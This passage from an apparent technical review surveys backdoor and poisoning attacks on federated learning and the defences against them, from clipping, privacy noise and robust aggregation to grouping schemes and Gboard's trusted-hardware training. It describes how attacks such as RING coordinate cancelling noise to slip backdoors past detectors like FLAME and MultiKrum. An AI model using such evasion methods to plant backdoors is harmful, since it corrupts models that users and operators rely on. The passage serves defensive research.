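Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) measured both defences in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a length limit of 10 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% without affecting the model's normal accuracy. The defences were less effective on text. With the same limit, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still had success rates of 62%, 60% and 70%. Weak noise reduced the first two to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, the success rate was 43% with a limit of 15 and about 35% when weak noise was added.

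These amounts of noise are too small to protect anyone's data, as Naseri and colleagues acknowledge. Later work still uses the label "differential privacy" for similar settings. *DOPA* (2025) tests its single-client backdoor attack against a length limit of 1 and noise of 0.0015. Even if the server added this noise to an average over 100 clients, the noise multiplier would be only 0.15. In the simulation by Kairouz and colleagues, a multiplier twice as large gave an ε of 234.

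Length limits also work less well against attacks that need only short updates. *FTA* (2023) tested a limit that the server recalculated every round from the average length of the updates, excluding the longest and shortest. The limit weakened earlier backdoor attacks on three image datasets. It had less effect on the paper's own attack, which adapts the trigger to each image so that the model has to change less. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, that attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time.

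### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments give the attacker a large share of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that such shares are unrealistic for phones. They noted that studies of attacks on overall accuracy usually assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of those would control 250 million phones.

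They considered it realistic for an attacker to compromise at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 per device, not counting the cost of modifying the phones, avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. They argued that anyone with this much access could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

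Their simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, of which 25 to 50 took part in each round. The table shows the accuracy they report for plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

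The paper gives inconsistent results for FEMNIST. Its table shows a loss of 10 percentage points from update poisoning and 2 from data poisoning, but its detailed results show losses of about 2 and 5. If the table is right, one malicious client in 10,000 can make an undefended model lose 9 or 10 points.

The evidence for length limits is stronger. With a limit, attacks by up to 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings, similar to the loss with the trimmed mean or MultiKrum. Even when 0.1% of clients kept up the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. A length limit also takes much less computing time than MultiKrum, whose computing time grows with the square of the number of clients. Because the server does not need to compare updates, a length limit can work with secure aggregation if clients prove that they obey it.

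The experiments used small cohorts and reported the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, and both choices make plain averaging look safer than it is. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a cohort of 50 includes one of them in about one round in 200. A cohort of 5,000, which some production systems use, would include at least one in about 39% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that larger cohorts make update poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, because one selected attacker is enough to ruin the model. Because they reported the highest accuracy, a model that did well until an attacker destroyed it would still get a good score.

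### Replies to the low estimates

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. In the earlier word-prediction experiment, 8 of 80,000 clients were compromised, or 0.01%, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Without a length limit, these clients were enough to make the model give the attacker's word half of the time.

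Wang and co-workers gave more reason for concern in 2020 with backdoors that use rare inputs, which few honest updates counteract. Weak noise can suppress these backdoors, but it also lowers accuracy on normal inputs.

*XFED* disputes the conclusion about plain averaging. Its attackers do not communicate, so malware could infect each phone separately and alter that phone's updates using only what is on it, including the successive models the server sends. The attack uses these models to estimate how far an update can stray without looking unusual.

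When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, 15 with the trimmed mean, 12 with MultiKrum and 79 with FLAME, which groups similar updates and discards the rest. When 5% were malicious, the attack still defeated five of the defences, including FLAME. A larger test simulated 50,000 clients, with 500 taking part in each round and 20% again malicious.

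An attack is easier to run if the infected phones don't have to communicate, but the attacker still has to infect them. Five percent of Gboard's installations would be 50 million, 500 times as many as the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Their argument relies mainly on a defence that *XFED* did not test, a simple limit on the length of updates. *XFED* shows that several more elaborate defences are weaker than their designers believed, but not whether 0.01% of phones can do serious damage when updates are limited in length.

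The best defence in these experiments was FLTrust, in which the server compares each client's update with one it computes from its own small, clean dataset. With FLTrust, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by only 7 points. But the server has to see every update and needs representative data. When one class was overrepresented in the server's dataset for the Purchase task, accuracy fell from 74% to 62%.

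### When privacy noise weakens a backdoor

Experiments with meaningful amounts of noise show both a benefit and a drawback. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack with 1,000 clients per round, limiting each client's update to a length of 15 and adding noise of 0.01 to every value of the average. One client could change the average by at most 15/1,000 = 0.015, so the noise multiplier was 0.01/0.015, or about 0.67. They did not calculate an ε for the whole training run.

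The attack still worked for some sentences if at least 5% of the clients in a round were malicious. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoor required an update longer than the clipping limit. Lower limits and more noise could stop the attack altogether, but they greatly reduced the accuracy of the model. Clipping mattered more than noise, since the backdoor still succeeded a quarter of the time with ten times as much noise.

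If only 0.01% of all phones were malicious, random cohorts of 1,000 phones would include an average of one attacker every ten rounds and would almost never include 50. The experiment is therefore more reassuring for large populations of phones than the researchers' conclusion suggests, at least for attacks that have to succeed in one round. It is less reassuring if an attacker can register many fake clients.

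Naseri and colleagues also tested local differential privacy. On the Reddit comments, an ε of 1.7 reduced the success rates of the three backdoors to 45%, 43% and 55%, lower than with weak noise. But in another experiment, the model was only 62% accurate with local noise at an ε of 3, much worse than with a length limit or weak noise.

### When privacy noise gives attackers cover

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied what happens when clients add noise and the server also tries to detect malicious updates. They used 120 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 30 clients took part in each round. The privacy guarantee covered single training examples rather than a client's whole dataset, with an ε of 5 for handwritten digits and tweets and 20 for two sets of photographs.

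Attackers who add the required noise weaken their own backdoor. If they leave out the noise, the backdoor stays strong, but their updates look different from the noisy updates of honest clients. In the paper's attack, called RING, the attackers avoid this choice by coordinating their noise. Each update looks suitably noisy, but the noise cancels when the updates are added together, much as masks do in secure aggregation.

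The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded on MNIST with ε = 5. A rate of about 10% means it failed, because there are ten possible digits.

| Server's defence | Attackers add the required noise | Attackers add no noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| MultiKrum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
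| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

Across all datasets and defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the required noise and 51.9% for those who added none. The attack did not noticeably reduce normal accuracy, which stayed between 84% and 92% in the MNIST experiments. One defence, MultiKrum, helped the attack by keeping 97% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. This happened because MultiKrum selects updates that lie close to others, and the coordinated noise is slightly smaller than the honest clients' noise.

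The attack depends on enough noise to conceal it. When Li and colleagues weakened the privacy guarantee to ε = 10, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell to between 11% and 14% against MultiKrum, FLAME and FreqFed. The other three defences still failed. Stronger privacy did not stop the attack. At ε = 1 without a server defence, it succeeded 99% of the time, while the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 84%.

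RING also needs several attackers in the same round. With only two attackers among 30 clients, its success rate on MNIST against MESAS was 4%, because two sets of noise that cancel are exact opposites and easy to notice. When the server chose clients at random, an attacker controlling 10% of them succeeded between 81% and 98% of the time, and one controlling 5% succeeded less often. These shares are far above the estimates for phones. They are more plausible in a group of 120 institutions, though an attacker would have to break into several of them.

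The results for tweets are weak evidence. The model classified tweets as positive or negative and was right about 55% to 65% of the time, not much better than guessing. In most settings, the backdoor also succeeded more than 90% of the time without any special noise.

Li and colleagues tried to disrupt RING by having the server add noise. On MNIST, this reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing. The paper's stated values of ε for this test contradict its description of them as weak and strong privacy. Because the honest clients had already added noise, the test also provides little evidence about systems in which only the server adds it.

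If only the server adds noise, the clients' updates contain none for attackers to imitate. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the server cannot run any of these six defences, so attackers do not need to disguise their updates. Li and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, but they expect it to leave the backdoor intact because it does not change the sum of the updates. RING therefore matters most when clients add noise for privacy and the server inspects the noisy updates for security.

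### Defences designed for both problems

Some defences aim to provide both privacy and robustness. Gu, Li and Xiong's DP-BREM (2025) is designed for institutions that take part in every round. It keeps a running average of each client's updates, called momentum, and combines these averages instead of the latest updates. Averaging partly cancels the random variation in an honest client's updates, but not a small push that an attacker repeats every round. If the variation is independent from round to round, averaging ten rounds cuts it to about a third. The server adds the privacy noise after combining the averages, and a second version uses secure aggregation so that clients do not have to trust the server. Li and colleagues cite DP-BREM but did not test RING against it.

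A simpler design combines client noise with the trimmed mean. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested it on 12,000 artificial records meant to resemble data from fraud detection or medical risk scoring. Five of the 20 clients were malicious, and each reversed and doubled its update. About 30% of the records belonged to the class the model was supposed to find. The F1 score measures how well the model found them, and is low if it misses many of them or raises many false alarms.

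| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Attack, noise only | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean only | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean and noise | 0.651 | 0.119 |

Robust aggregation recovered about half of the F1 score lost to the attack, but adding noise removed most of this gain. With both robust aggregation and noise, accuracy was lower than with no defence. Always predicting the more common class would have given an accuracy of about 70%, higher than that of three of the four attacked models trained with noise or plain averaging.

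The privacy guarantee is also much weaker than the study suggests. The study's formula gives an ε of about 9 for the noise multiplier of 0.2, but it assumes that only one client in 20 takes part in each round. All 20 took part in all 60 rounds. By the zCDP formulas given earlier, ρ is 12.5 per round and 750 in total, which corresponds to an ε of about 940. So the noise provided no meaningful privacy, even though it undid most of the benefit of robust aggregation.

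This was a small simulation, with fewer than 500 training records per client on average, one simple attack and no real bank or hospital data. The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of attackers. If all honest updates were the same, five attackers would reduce the average to a quarter of its normal size, and seven would push it slightly in the wrong direction. In Nayak's tests, plain averaging did nearly as well as in clean training when fewer than 20% of clients were malicious, but its accuracy fell to 0.32 at 35%. The trimmed mean also began to fail at around 30%, the share it discarded at each end. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning against underestimating the number of attackers.

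### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement about differential privacy comes from who adds the noise. Like Naseri and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that noise can weaken a backdoor if the attackers add it too. With two attackers among 30 clients on MNIST and no other defence, the backdoor succeeded 41% of the time when the attackers added noise and 89% when they did not. If the server adds the noise, the defence does not depend on the attackers' cooperation.

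The duration and timing of an attack both affect its success. A limit on the size of each update can defeat an attacker who appears once with an enormous update, but it gives less protection against one who returns repeatedly with small updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training quickly disappeared, whereas those planted when the model had almost converged tended to last. Measuring success immediately after the attack can therefore lead to a different conclusion from measuring it at the end of training. Papers also differ in which rounds they use to report accuracy. *XFED* averages it over the last tenth of training, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best round.

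Defences that detect unusual updates also depend on how similar the honest clients' data is. Most of the *XFED* experiments gave all clients similar data. In Li and colleagues' tests on tweets, FLAME kept most of RING's malicious updates under one way of dividing the data among clients and detected them under another. When data is heterogeneous, some robust rules also reduce accuracy even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.9% for Krum on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging or a length limit.

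Finally, experiments differ in what the attacker knows. Sun and colleagues could reveal the length limit to the attacker because clipping works the same way whether or not the limit is secret. A detector tested only against attackers unaware of it may fail against attackers who train their updates to pass its test, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. Keeping defences secret would not reliably protect the system, since RING and the attack in *XFED* require no knowledge of them.

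## Grouping users: effects on privacy and poisoning

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of all clients' updates, so the server can't compare updates to detect poisoning. As a compromise, the server can learn the sums of several small random groups and compare those. Researchers call this clustering, but they also use that word for grouping clients with similar data. The aims are nearly opposite, since random groups hide individual clients while clusters of similar clients show how clients differ. Here, "group" means a random set of clients and "cluster" means a set of clients with similar data.

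### Comparing the sums of random groups

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) proposed a framework called SHARE. In each round, the server randomly divides the clients into groups of equal size, and each group runs secure aggregation separately. The server learns one average per group and combines these averages with a robust rule, such as the median or Krum. SHARE reduces to ordinary robust aggregation, without privacy, if each group has one client, and to ordinary secure aggregation, without robustness, if all clients are in one group.

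One attacker can give its group's average any value, so a group is safe only if all its members are honest. If a fraction f of clients is malicious and each group has g members, the expected share of clean groups is about

$$(1-f)^g$$

If 10% of users are malicious (f = 10%), 59% of groups of five are clean, meaning they have no malicious members, but only 35% of groups of ten are. A median needs more than half of its inputs to be clean, so groups can have at most six members. With f = 1%, they can have up to 68 members.

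These are averages, and individual rounds can differ widely from them when there are few groups. Suppose the server draws 60 clients each round from a large population of which 10% is malicious. Most groups are clean in only about 46% of rounds if the clients form ten groups of six, but in about 98% if they form 20 groups of three.

Velicheti and colleagues show that grouping divides the number of attackers an aggregation rule is sure to tolerate by the group size, because in the worst case every attacker lands in a different group. For a median, the group size g must therefore be less than 1/(2f), where f is the fraction of users who are attackers.

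| Malicious clients | Clean groups of 5 | Clean groups of 10 | Largest g with mostly clean groups on average | Largest g with a guaranteed clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6 | 4 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 68 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 692 | 499 |

Grouping hides each client's update among those of its group instead of the whole cohort. If 10% of clients are malicious, a group has at most six members, and the server can subtract the updates of any who collude with it. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes a system that tries to limit this leak by revealing only the most significant bits of each group's model, on the theory that a coarse version is enough to detect a backdoor.

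Grouping also helps when clients' data is heterogeneous, because averaging makes an unusual honest client less conspicuous. Velicheti and colleagues gave each client photographs from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even without attackers, the median and Krum failed on individual updates but did better on group averages. However, averaging makes attackers less conspicuous too. If honest updates vary independently, the variation in a group's sum grows with the square root of the group size. An attacker in a group of 100 can therefore deviate ten times as much as a typical client before the sum looks unusual.

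### Dropouts and regrouping

Dropouts matter more in small groups. If 10% of clients drop out, a cohort of 1,000 hides each remaining client among about 900. With groups of six, only 53% keep all their members, and 10% shrink to four. SHARE can recover a group's sum after two of its six members drop out. If three or more drop out, which happens in 1.6% of groups, the server cannot remove the masks, so it loses the group's sum. Requiring five survivors would prevent the server from recovering a sum over only four clients, but it would then lose the sums of 11% of groups.

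Honest clients also lose their influence when the robust rule discards a group because of one attacker. With f = 10% and groups of six, 41% of honest clients share a group with an attacker. SHARE can therefore regroup the same updates several times within a round and average the results. After three groupings, only about 7% of honest clients have shared a group with an attacker every time.

Regrouping users helps more with Zeno++ than with a median. Regrouping does not let a median tolerate more attackers, because most groups in every grouping must still be free of them. Zeno++ scores each group's average using the server's own validation data and can accept attacker-free groups even when they are a minority. Velicheti and colleagues found that using several groupings improved accuracy under Zeno++ when groups were large or many clients were malicious.

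However, each grouping gives the server new sums of the same updates. Suppose four clients hold the values 5, 7, 11 and 2. The first grouping pairs clients 1 and 2, which gives the server a sum of 12. The second pairs clients 1 and 3, which gives 16, and the third pairs clients 2 and 3, which gives 18. The server can then calculate client 1's value as (12 + 16 − 18)/2 = 5.

Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge this leak and calculate that the server needs at least g groupings to recover every update, but their default was ten groupings. With 60 clients in groups of three, the server gets 200 sums of 60 unknown updates, which is almost certainly enough to recover them all. Experiments with these settings show how robust SHARE is, but an honest-but-curious server could have undone its privacy protection.

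Regrouping clients only between training rounds, when they send new updates, is safer than regrouping them within a round. Attackers then spoil the contributions of different honest clients each time, and the server's sums cover different updates, which makes individual updates harder to work out. Institutions whose updates change little from round to round remain more exposed.

### Finding attackers with overlapping groups

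*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups to identify attackers, much as a laboratory pools blood samples to find the few infected people. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group's model performs badly, the suspects are clients 1 and 4, because client 2 also belongs to the group whose model performs well. If both models perform badly, the simplest explanation is that client 2 is malicious.

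The server tests each group's model on a small validation dataset. It sorts the models by performance and parameters, and treats the best-performing set as clean. It then removes the likely attackers and continues with ordinary secure aggregation among the remaining clients.

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that no combination of the group sums isolates fewer than four clients. With five attackers, only about 15% of these groups are clean (free of attackers) on average, which is far too few for a median to work. FedGT can still work because it needs only enough clean groups to clear their members of suspicion, and it uses the validation data to identify those groups.

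The attackers labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, and melanomas as moles in ISIC2019, a dataset of skin images. The CIFAR-10 data was similar across clients, while the skin images came from different imaging systems and varied widely. One version of FedGT estimates the number of attackers and removes that many clients, while the other removes every client whose results look suspicious enough. RFA, the existing method used for comparison, approximates a kind of median through repeated secure sums. The table shows the results with five attackers. Attack success is the share of horses that the model classified as deer, or of melanomas that it classified as moles.

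| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ISIC2019: attack success | ISIC2019: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, suspicion threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| All attackers known and removed | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

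On the skin images, the suspicion threshold reduced the attack's success below the level achieved by removing exactly the malicious clients, but it also lowered accuracy by more than five points. It had also removed honest clients with unusual data. Even without an attack, accuracy on these images fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. A hospital with rare cases may therefore be excluded even when there is no attack.

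The server ran the test only once, in the fifth round of training for these two datasets. An attacker that behaved honestly through that round would escape detection. Testing every round would make this harder, but would also give the server more sums over small groups of users.

Validation data also helped in SHARE's tests. Velicheti and colleagues used 60 clients, 12 of which trained on false CIFAR-10 labels. With Zeno++, which uses validation data, the model was as accurate as it was without an attack for every group size tested. With Krum or the trimmed mean, groups of three worked, but accuracy fell as groups grew.

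Velicheti and colleagues explain the success with groups of three by noting that their trimmed mean discarded two thirds of the 20 group sums, which they take to mean it could tolerate up to 40/3, or about 13, attackers. But a trimmed mean discards half of that number from each end, so it is sure to withstand only six bad sums, and the 12 attackers could have spoiled 12. Training probably succeeded anyway because false labels are a mild attack.

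### Separate models for similar clients

Clustered federated learning groups similar clients so that each cluster can have its own model. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) does this after ordinary training has stopped improving. At that point, the clients' updates add up to about zero. If one model suits all the clients, each update is also close to zero. But if half the updates would raise a parameter by 0.3 and the other half would lower it by 0.3, no single model suits everyone, and the server can separate the clients by the direction of their updates.

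*An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Yin, 2020) introduced the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which forms clusters during training. The server sends several models to every client in the cohort. Each client measures the error of each model on its own data, trains the one with the lowest error and returns it with the number of its cluster. The server averages the models within each cluster and repeats the process. Clients can switch clusters as the models improve.

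On test sets based on MNIST and CIFAR-10, IFCA beat the methods it was compared with by 5% to 8%. Its convergence proof requires good enough initial models, though in Ghosh and Yin's experiments it also worked when they started from random models several times. The designer must also choose the number of clusters. In one test in *Your Data, My Model* (2024), the data had five clusters but IFCA was set to use two, and it did much worse than a method that did not need to be given the number. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a variant in which the server first compares the clients and uses the result to set the number of clusters.

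In Sattler and colleagues' algorithm, the server needs information about how individual updates compare, although they say that a privacy-preserving version is possible. IFCA's server needs only each client's choice of cluster and the sum of the updates in each cluster, so secure aggregation can run inside the clusters.

Clients can also hide which cluster they chose. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) gives a formula for IFCA that multiplies a client's update by 1 for its own cluster and by 0 for the others. A client could upload all these products under masks, and the server would learn only each cluster's total and size. With five clusters, the upload would be five times as long. If only one client in the cohort belonged to a cluster, that cluster's total would still be that client's update.

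### What a small cluster reveals

Cluster membership can be sensitive. If hospitals are clustered by the diseases they treat, or phones by their owners' dialects, knowing which cluster a client is in reveals something about its data, even without an attack on its updates. *Fed-BRDECS* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that sort data points within each client, where the counts may show how common a group of patients is. Adding noise to the counts may not hide this unless the noise is large enough to make them much less useful.

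A small cluster's model also reveals more about its training data. Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, tested this with IFCA and 200 clients, divided into a majority and a minority with different versions of MNIST. When the minority made up 10% of clients, an attacker could tell with 81% accuracy whether an image had been in the minority's training data, compared with 51.5% for the majority and 50% for guessing. The attack's accuracy fell to 63% when the minority's share was 30%, and to 52% when the clusters were equal. The attack uses only the finished model, so secure aggregation would not prevent it.

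As a remedy, Jung and colleagues propose that the server attack each model itself and tell the clients how vulnerable it is. Privacy-conscious clients can then choose a safer model that fits their data less well. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly reduce the risk of an attack. It could even increase the risk for clients who stay in a small cluster after others have left.

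Differential privacy would protect the minority, but it would add more noise to the average of a small cluster than to that of a large cohort. A cluster of 100 clients needs as much noise on its sum as a cohort of 10,000, so the noise in its average is 100 times as large. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a substantial privacy risk when clustering singles out a few clients, and *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) leaves privacy budgets for clusters to later work.

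Small clusters are also easier to poison. An IFCA client chooses its own cluster, and the server cannot check that the choice fits the client's data. Suppose 200 clients include an honest minority cluster of 20. If ten attackers all joined that cluster, they would make up a third of it but only about 5% of all clients. Curious clients can learn about a small cluster without joining it, because IFCA sends every cluster's model to the whole cohort. By comparing two successive versions of the model, they can see the average change from only a few clients.

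Clustering can also isolate attackers. According to *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023), earlier researchers used IFCA to put Byzantine machines in a separate cluster so they could not harm the others. This works only if the attackers' updates differ from everyone else's.

### Discarding clients outside the main cluster

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses clusters to decide which updates to reject. The server first compares the directions of all updates, which an attacker cannot change by making its update longer or shorter. It then looks for one cluster containing more than half of the clients and discards the updates outside it. Next, it clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates, including the discarded ones. Finally, it adds noise to the average.

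Earlier defences split the updates into two clusters and rejected the smaller one. This removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. It also fails if attackers plant several different backdoors, because one set of malicious updates can land in the rejected cluster while another is grouped with the honest updates. FLAME does not fix the number of clusters and treats everything outside the majority as an outlier.

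On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, FLAME reduced one backdoor's success rate from 81.9% to 0%, while normal accuracy was 91.9%. Against a backdoor that used rare inputs, it reduced the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

Clipping and noise sometimes stopped backdoors that the filter missed. In a test on network traffic from household devices, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and varied the amount of poisoned data they used, which left no gap between their updates and the honest ones. The backdoor succeeded every time when the server used only the filter, but never when it also used clipping and noise. The filter also missed malicious updates when each CIFAR-10 client had images from only one class, yet the backdoor still failed and accuracy fell only to 91.0%. The server can apply clipping and noise without knowing which clients resemble one another.

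These results come from FLAME's designers, and later attacks, including RING and the one in *XFED*, got past FLAME. FLAME also has to compare every pair of updates. In a version by Nguyen and colleagues, two non-colluding servers compare the updates using secret shares, but Zhang and colleagues report that such a version is very slow.

### Where grouping eases the conflict

Random groups work best for large populations of phones. Suppose 0.01% of phones are malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for update poisoning, and a cohort of 5,000 is split into ten groups of 500. About 95% of the groups will contain no malicious phones, so a median over the groups is safe in almost every round, and each phone's update is combined with 499 others. Google's first production system already split cohorts into groups of a few hundred phones to save computation. A server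 that already receives the group sums can compare them with no further loss of privacy.

For institutions, grouping mostly replaces one problem with another. If two of ten hospitals may be malicious, taking a median requires at least five groups to guarantee that most have no malicious member, which leaves two hospitals in each. Each hospital's update is then hidden only by its partner's, so the server can recover it if the partner colludes. Group testing allows larger groups, but the server needs representative validation data and is most likely to exclude hospitals with unusual patients.

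Grouping similar clients does not resolve the conflict either, because an honest minority and a coordinated attack can look the same to the server. If 40 of 100 hospitals serve a distinct population, FLAME may discard all 40 as outliers, while IFCA could give them a model of their own. But IFCA would also give 40 attackers their own model, or let them join the honest minority's cluster. To tell the two groups apart, the server needs trustworthy information about the clients' data, which federated learning is meant to keep from it.

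## What deployed systems show

Most of the evidence on dropouts and poisoning so far comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the dropout rate and the number of attackers. A deployed system has to work with whichever phones are charging on a given night. Gboard is a useful case because Google has trained the keyboard's language models in two very different ways, and Daly and colleagues measured both.

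### Gboard's older system

In the older system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them. Secure aggregation, and later Willow, hid each upload in a sum. Daly and colleagues say that Google combined these protocols with distributed differential privacy. An earlier account, *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), reports that Google used distributed noise for a model that helps Android users select text. But the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google could only test whether the model had memorised its training data.

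Gboard's formal privacy guarantees came from correlated noise that the server added. Google launched more than 30 Gboard language models this way, with ρ between 0.0144 and 1.86, which corresponds to ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, one device's data can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely at the lowest ε and up to almost 900,000 times as likely at the highest. Both bounds hold only if the server actually adds the noise.

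The older system was also hard to run. The server had to gather a whole cohort before a round could start. According to *Federated Learning in Practice*, time-outs and minimum cohort sizes meant that a small change could make a round fail. Rounds failed so often in normal operation that engineers struggled to tell these failures from real faults.

### How the new system works

In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced the new system, which trains on phones' encrypted data inside trusted hardware. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic design. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's key service, which Google first used to collect statistics.

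The design depends on attestation, which lets a phone check what software a remote server is running. A program's fingerprint is a short number computed from its code, and it changes if the code does. When the trusted hardware starts, the chip fingerprints the first piece of software and signs the result with a key certified by the manufacturer. That software fingerprints the next layer before starting it, and so on up to the application. Google publishes the source code, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare fingerprints.

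Training then takes these steps:

1. The key service starts inside trusted hardware and creates a pair of keys. The public key encrypts data, and the private key never leaves the hardware unprotected.
2. A phone downloads the public key, the attestation and an access policy. The policy contains the whole training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
3. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. Google therefore can't secretly give one phone a different policy from the rest.
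4. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. It can then disconnect.
5. When enough data has arrived, Google starts the training program in trusted hardware. The key service compares the program's attestation with the policy before it releases any decryption keys.
6. The main machine shares out the work among other trusted machines, after checking their attestations too. It releases only models that contain the required noise.

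Daly and colleagues print an example policy that includes a program that stops if the privacy loss would exceed ρ = 0.58. While the program runs, Google can still load settings and even a confidential routine for processing each user's data. Auditors cannot read these, but they can check that the public part of the program enforces the privacy guarantee whatever Google loads.

If the operator could repeatedly rerun a round after a crash, using the same data and fresh noise each time, it could average the results to remove most of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records the last release and doesn't let a program resume from before it. For example, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 can resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205. Restarting the key service to erase this record would also destroy the keys to the data.

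The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, the program has 24 days to finish training. Cheu and colleagues call this limit best-effort because trusted hardware has no reliable clock of its own.

### Which phones take part

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, 35.5 million devices were available to the older system's server, meaning they were charging and on wi-fi. Of these, only 8.5 million (24%) contributed to the model, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work at least once but never finished it.

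Of the 15 million devices that received work, 43% never contributed. Google's 2019 account gave an average dropout rate of only 6% to 10% per round. The first figure counts devices and the second averages over rounds, so the second can stay low even if some phones fail every time. Simulations in which every client drops out with the same probability leave out this pattern. They also leave out the older system's bias toward phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

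The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Few phones failed partway, because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Most available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

At 6,500 contributions per round, 3,000 rounds require 19.5 million. In the older system, each participating device supplied 2.3 contributions on average. The new one used each upload 1.1 times on average, which reduces the privacy loss.

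### Stronger privacy with the same typing quality

For an English model, the new system gathered 11.8 million uploads. Using 6,500 per round, it could run for about 1,800 rounds before reusing any upload. This is why no device took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds under the improved schedule described earlier.

Daly and colleagues then compared models trained in the new system with the English model already in use, giving each version to 3.5 million devices. The best new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one. These correspond to ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3, respectively, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, using the conversion formula given earlier. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

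The live test therefore shows that privacy improved while the keyboard worked as well as before. Moving training off the phone should allow larger models, but Google has not yet shown this. Its largest model in the new system has 10 million parameters, which is no larger than phones can train, since *Federated Learning in Practice* put their practical limit at 10 to 20 million. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware and faster communication between machines.

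### Trusting hardware instead of cryptography

The new system fixes several weaknesses of the older one. A phone can verify before uploading that the server's program will add noise. The program adds the full amount even if every other upload is fake, which distributed noise cannot guarantee. The server also no longer sends phones a model to train on, which should rule out the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, where the server sends different models to different clients.

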